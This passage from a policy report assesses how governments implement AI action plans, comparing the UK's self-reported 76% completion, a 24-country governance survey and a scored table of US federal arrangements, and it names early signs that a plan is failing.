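Some of the achievements are actual results, such as AI now assisting with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, about 2.4 million scans. Others are steps towards results. Ministers had designated five "growth zones" for data centres, but by the report's own account these still have to move "from designation to delivery". The government had also launched a call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab, a scheme to try out products that current rules hold back.

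The safety section is short but fairly concrete. AISI received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. The government had also created an £11 million fund for AI assurance, which means checking other companies' systems, though applications weren't due to open until the spring. By the seven-point test, AISI has a lead body, money and published research, but no legal authority and no penalty for a developer that refuses. A self-assessment limited to whether ministers kept their promises can't show these gaps, because ministers hadn't promised to close them in this plan.

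Outside readers mostly accepted the count but disputed what it meant. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, and MLex also found the least progress in that area. Another law firm, CMS (2026), found from the dashboard that work to reform text and data mining law hadn't begun. The trade body techUK welcomed the report but titled its response *Delivery must now be the focus*. The harshest reaction was *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (Li, 2026), which called the response to the anniversary a "predictable flurry of reassurance".

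None of these critics did their own count of the 50 actions, so there is no other figure to compare with 76%. The American plan, by contrast, has an outside count from the Wilson Center, but the Center's suggestion that Congress require a regular public report implies that the administration doesn't publish one. A second American tracker, from CSET (2025), has data up to November 2025. It lists who is responsible for each provision and what type of action it calls for, which covers the first of the seven points, but it doesn't measure completion.

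The British figure of 76% counts commitments that ministers say they have met, while the American figure of 7% counts only finished public outputs under a strict standard. The two figures therefore can't show how much better one country delivers than the other. If the Wilson Center had also counted partial implementation, the American figure would have been 59%.

A government's report on itself is usually reliable about particular facts, such as how many scans a hospital system has run, because journalists and legislators can catch a false one. It is much less reliable about whether a commitment has been met, because the government decides what counts as meeting it. One compromise is to pay an outsider to judge, as the European Commission did for an older AI plan when it funded the review described in OECD's *Tracking Europe’s progress on AI*. The reviewer still depends on the client for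 its fee, but the client no longer decides what counts as finished.

### Twenty-four countries compared

Comparing plans can help show whether a weakness is limited to one plan or common, which reviews of single plans can't do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, is one such comparison. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of an annual Chinese government event. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions. Contributors included Western researchers, along with companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which develop frontier models themselves.

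The researchers assessed 24 countries: thirteen high-income (including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea), eight upper-middle-income (including China and Brazil) and three poorer ones (India, Egypt and Ethiopia). They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, mainly from laws, official announcements and membership lists available by 31 August 2026. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. A country in either of the top two tiers on an indicator counts as having "relatively stable arrangements".

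| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Government resources and follow-through | 7 |
| Sharing risk information across borders, with joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling deployment | 5 |

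Most of these governments watch for AI risks in general, but only a quarter have a dependable way to hear about an actual incident. Fewer than 40% have stable arrangements for evaluations such as red teaming, around 40% for emergency response, including recovery and reviews afterwards, and a little over 40% for independent verification. Australia was in the sample, and the Medicare breach illustrates what can go wrong.

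Other trackers should copy how the World Internet Conference researchers assessed implementation. They wanted records of something that had happened, such as an enforcement decision or an exercise, and didn't accept the adoption of a rule as proof.

Even so, some of the tiers are easy to reach. A country can reach the second-highest tier for laws with one state or provincial AI law and one investigation of an AI product, so the United States could score well there without any federal frontier AI law. The assessment also misses whatever a government doesn't publish, and it leaves out military AI. The researchers chose not to rank countries or add up their scores, which is sensible given how uneven the evidence is, but it also means that no government in the sample, including China's, faces the embarrassment of a low ranking.

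### Scoring Washington in December 2026

The table below roughly scores federal arrangements on each of the seven points. A 2 means that they clearly meet the point, a 1 that they meet it partly or only for some measures, and a 0 that they don't meet it. State laws don't count.

| Line of effort | Lead | Authority | Deadline | Money | Result | Consequence | Review | Total (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
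| Interim safeguards | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| State capacity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Research and standards | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Permanent law | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| International agreements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total (of 10) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 31 of 70 |

The interim safeguards are the June order and the September accord. They do well on deadlines because agencies finished the testing framework on time and the accord now has dates in December and January. They get only one point for review, because under the accord company boards will aim to check compliance by the end of January.

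State capacity mostly scores one. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) both test models without a clear division of work, and CAISI has a small budget for a long list of tasks. The Super Intelligence Force has a report due around 1 February, after which the White House must decide whether to continue the Force's work.

Research scores highest, mainly because an agency can award grants under its ordinary powers without anyone else's agreement. But AI Forge, the main programme, still had no active projects in late August, so a high score doesn't mean that the work is done.

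Permanent law gets one point for having identifiable sponsors and another for a public bill, the FRONTIER Act. The administration set one legislative deadline when an order of 29 September gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline score stays at 0 because a definition creates no duties. The accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

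International agreements include both export controls, which are backed by a statute and criminal penalties, and the incident channel with China, which is backed by neither.

At least five of these scores are open to dispute:

- Interim safeguards, consequence (0). De Mooy thinks that laboratories cooperate because resisting would cost them more, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June supports her. Someone who counts informal pressure would give 1.
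- Interim safeguards, money (1). The NSA's budget is classified, so this is a guess, and the right score could be 0 or 2.
- State capacity, result (1). CAISI's published evaluations might deserve 2, or 0 if only use of the findings counts.
- Research, money (2). Anyone who thinks $40 million is too little for AI Forge would give 1.
- Permanent law, authority (0). Congress plainly has the power to pass a law, so a person scoring the attempt, and not the duties now in force, would give 2.

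If all five were reversed, permanent law would still rank last, with 4. Interim safeguards could overtake research, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

The columns are more useful to a drafter than the rows. They show that Washington is quite good at naming someone to lead but bad at deciding what happens if nothing gets done. This is close to the international pattern, in which institutions come first and verification lags. One easy improvement would be a new order that publishes the framework's criteria and sets a date to review it, which would add two points without a vote in Congress. Beyond this, the totals shouldn't carry much weight, because the points aren't interchangeable, and generous funding, for example, doesn't help testers who have no right to see the model.

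### Early signs of failure

Readers can usually tell from the verbs in a progress report when officials are counting documents as results. "Launched", "designated" and "announced" describe the government's own activity. Another sign is a change of units between the target and the reported progress. Britain aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills but reports that it has delivered more than a million courses, so a worker who takes three courses is counted three times. Reviewers can correct for counting documents as results by asking who has used each document and what they did differently.

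A coordinating body without a budget is easy to recognise early because it has no permanent staff, its members have full-time jobs elsewhere, and its first product is a report. The Super Intelligence Force seems to fit this description, though on 3 December officials and companies agreed on dates, which shows that senior people can get something done without much money. A better indication will be whether anyone checks in January that the companies kept those dates. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggested in July 2025 that the government could set up a group to coordinate its response to major AI incidents, modelled on the one it uses for serious cyberattacks.

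Officials often don't announce missed deadlines because they have no reason to. In May 2025 President Trump gave the White House science office 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the DNA screening framework. More than a year after that deadline, the Wilson Center was still looking for a replacement with proper enforcement. The 60-day deadline for defining "super intelligence" passed on 28 November 2026, and there seems to be no public information on whether officials met that one either. A government could avoid this by publishing every deadline in a plan on one page and marking each as met or missed on the day it falls due.

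Growth targets tend to displace safety tasks gradually, and the best early evidence of this is the order in which a government acts. IAPS noted that all three executive orders released with the Action Plan promoted AI development and none covered the plan's security measures. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarised the plan to Congress as three priorities, none of which was security: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. The June order on AI security came more than ten months after the plan.

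Slow progress on "regulation" is not enough to show displacement, though. In the British plan, much of the work under that heading is meant to help companies bring products to market, so the delays held up growth measures, while AISI received its funding. A fair test has to compare safety tasks with growth tasks, and neither the Wilson Center's totals nor the British 76% separates the two.
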